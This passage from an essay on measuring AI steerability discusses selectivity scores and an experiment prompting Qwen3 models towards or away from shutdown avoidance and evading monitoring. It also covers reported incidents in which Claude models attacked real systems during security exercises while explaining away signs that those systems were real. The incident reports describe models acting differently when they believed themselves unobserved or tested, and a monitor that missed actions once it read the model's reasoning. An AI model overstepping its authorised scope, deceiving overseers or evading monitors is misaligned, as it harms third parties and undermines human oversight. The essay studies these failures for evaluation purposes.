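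The figure of 0.2 is based on the assumption that a compliant model obeys everybody. A model that obeyed only its developer, including about which requests to refuse, would pass this test almost as easily as an aligned one. For such a model, high selectivity would show that the developer had chosen good rules and that the model follows them in the situations tested.

Selectivity also requires a standard for deciding which requests are legitimate, and no steerability test supplies one. Hierarchy tests use the source of an instruction as the criterion, but a test based only on rank would reward a sales assistant model for obeying a company that told it to hide a cancellation fee. A model can also be at fault for following rules, since Lazar reports that current models insist that users comply with even absurd, unjust or illegitimate rules. The content of the request is another possible criterion,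 but Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the acceptable attributes may be subjective or arbitrary. The "commonsense bounds" of Snoswell and colleagues do not settle that choice either.

This choice can change a score without any change in the model's behaviour. Suppose the test had 100 requests of each kind, and a second panel considered 20 of the illegitimate ones legitimate. If Q followed none of these 20, then under the second panel's labels it followed 85 of 120 legitimate requests (71%) and 5 of 80 illegitimate ones (6%). Its selectivity falls from 0.80 to 0.65. An evaluator could have several panels with different outlooks label the requests and report the score under each panel's labels.

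### Authorised and unauthorised steering

Hoscilowicz uses a similar distinction for real models. Authorised steerability is the ability of developers and users to get the behaviour they intend, and unauthorised steerability is the ability of attackers to get behaviour the developer has disallowed. A developer wants the first to be high and the second to be low.

The experiment uses InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios that give a model the chance to do things like avoid shutdown, copy itself or evade monitoring. Such behaviour is called instrumental because it would help with almost any goal. Hoscilowicz added one of two short suffixes to each prompt. One encouraged the model to complete its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed, and the other forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour. An LLM judge then decided whether each response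 proposed or endorsed instrumental behaviour.

The six models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 in two sizes, each with a base model, an "Instruct" version trained to follow prompts and a "Thinking" version trained for longer reasoning. The last column of the table is a rough selectivity score calculated from the published figures. In this calculation, the restraining suffix is legitimate, the encouraging one is illegitimate, and every response without instrumental behaviour counts as following the restraining suffix.

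| | Instrumental, encouraged | Instrumental, restrained | Gap (points) | Rough selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42.4 | 0.11 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% | 67.6 | 0.24 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% | 71.8 | 0.08 |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.7 | 0.15 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 | 0.15 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% | 69.0 | 0.23 |

Hoscilowicz measures steerability as the gap between the results under the two suffixes. By this measure, the larger Instruct model is more than twice as steerable as its base model (78.9 points against 34.7), yet the two have the same rough selectivity. The Instruct model obeyed both the restraining and the encouraging suffix more often than the base model did. Its training seems to have made it better at following short instructions, whatever their content.

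Hoscilowicz also finds that, under the restraining suffix, the larger Instruct and Thinking models showed less instrumental behaviour than the smaller ones. For the Instruct models, the difference is between two responses out of 71 (2.8%) and three (4.2%), which is too small to be evidence about the effect of model size. Hoscilowicz warns against interpreting differences of a few points, but the large gaps are much more reliable.

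The results show that a short suffix can steer the models in either direction, but they don't measure how well a model recognises authority. Both suffixes occupied the same place in the prompt, and nothing marked one as the developer's and the other as an attacker's, so the models could only have told them apart by content. The comparison also has no run without a suffix, so it doesn't show how much of the good behaviour was due to the restraining suffix rather than the models' default.

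A fuller test would put each suffix in the system prompt in some runs and in an untrusted document in others, and add a run with neither suffix. The model would be responding to the source if it obeyed whatever was in the system prompt, and to the content if it obeyed the restraining suffix wherever it appeared. A developer might want both, for example a model that accepts a safety reminder from anyone but takes permission to act only from an authorised source.

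Prompt tests also don't cover attackers who change the model itself. Anyone can remove a downloadable model's refusals by training it further. Hoscilowicz argues that the only widely used way to keep authorised steerability high and unauthorised steerability lower is to withhold the weights and offer access through an interface the developer controls. A selectivity score from prompts would therefore be weak evidence of what people could do with a model after downloading it.

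### When models stay on task and are still misaligned

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises where a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or hidden what they did. It still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they explained away evidence that the systems were real and continued the task when doing so could cause harm.

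A test that checked only whether the models worked on their assigned task would have given them a good score. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, so the models could cause harm without breaking an explicit rule about targets. But nobody who set the exercise wanted an attack on a real company. If steerability means doing what the instructor would have wanted, the incidents were also failures of steerability. The case therefore counts most strongly against scores that compare behaviour only with the wording of a prompt.

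The assessment also shows how much such a score can depend on timing. Anthropic replayed parts of the record of Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour concerned Anthropic most, with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and stopped 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Most steerability tests put the instruction directly before a single response, so they would record something like the 90% figure.

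Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, although it had hardly checked for authorisation on its own. A selectivity test with clearly labelled requests would show whether the model responds to such clues, but not whether it checks for authorisation without them.

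Anthropic also describes choosing between two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and was rewarded for accepting this. The other was trained without these tasks and had learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably made the model less aligned. A model that does tasks without objecting is likely to please users in both usability and steerability, though the two are different.

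These are Anthropic's findings about its own models. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to the records and to employees for a separate investigation.

### Evidence about motives

To tell an aligned model from a compliant one, an evaluator needs situations where they would behave differently. Hoscilowicz avoids drawing conclusions about a model's intentions because several incompatible accounts of its inner workings can fit the same outputs. This caution is reasonable for describing test results, but whoever deploys a model also has to predict its behavior in untested situations, which depends on whether the model responds to the relevant reasons or only to the prompt.

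A model's behaviour without steering instructions is one source of evidence about its alignment, because the model can't simply be complying with them. An evaluator could ask it to summarise a company's invoices, including one that reveals a skipped safety inspection, and check whether the summary mentions it. Few tests work this way. Snoswell and colleagues found that only one of the 69 papers required the model to find the morally relevant facts in unfiltered information. In their view, a neatly prepared scenario does 99% of the work for the model. A steering instruction that also names the principle leaves it even less to do. Good default behaviour may still be only a trained habit, so the invoices should differ from anything likely to appear in the model's training data.

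Ambiguous instructions test whether a model follows the purpose of a request or only its wording. An agent told to empty a support queue by Friday could answer the tickets, close them unanswered or ask which the manager prefers. Lazar expects such cases to become more common, because no list of rules can cover everything a capable agent might encounter. A model that always asks is safer than one that closes tickets unanswered, but it may be too slow to be useful, so an evaluator should score the three responses separately.

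A third source is how the model behaves when it believes nobody is watching. In follow-up questions about the incident, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers by default and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Anthropic considers the effect fairly small, but it suggests the model held back concerns when it expected people to see them. A difference like this is a reason not to take a model's answers at face value. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence of honesty, because the model might not have believed the note was private.

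Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to real systems.

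Evaluators can also change the facts that should matter and see whether the behaviour changes. In May's example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but can be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. A model steered to value honesty should therefore change its answer when told about the party but not when told the day. If both details change its answer, or neither does, it is probably not reasoning from the principle.

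Anthropic used this method to test Mythos 5's explanation that it acted as it did because its surroundings were simulated. If that had been the real reason, signs that the systems were real should have made it stop. Adding such signs at one point in the record raised the share of runs in which the model noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it kept acting outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only a clear statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the planned action completely, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

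In their survey, Snoswell and colleagues found no paper that checked whether a model's justification was the actual basis of its verdict. The incidents show why this check matters for LLM judges too. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because it accepted the reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. An evaluator who uses a judge to assess motives should therefore have it score the actions first without the reasoning, then with it, and read the cases where the verdicts differ.
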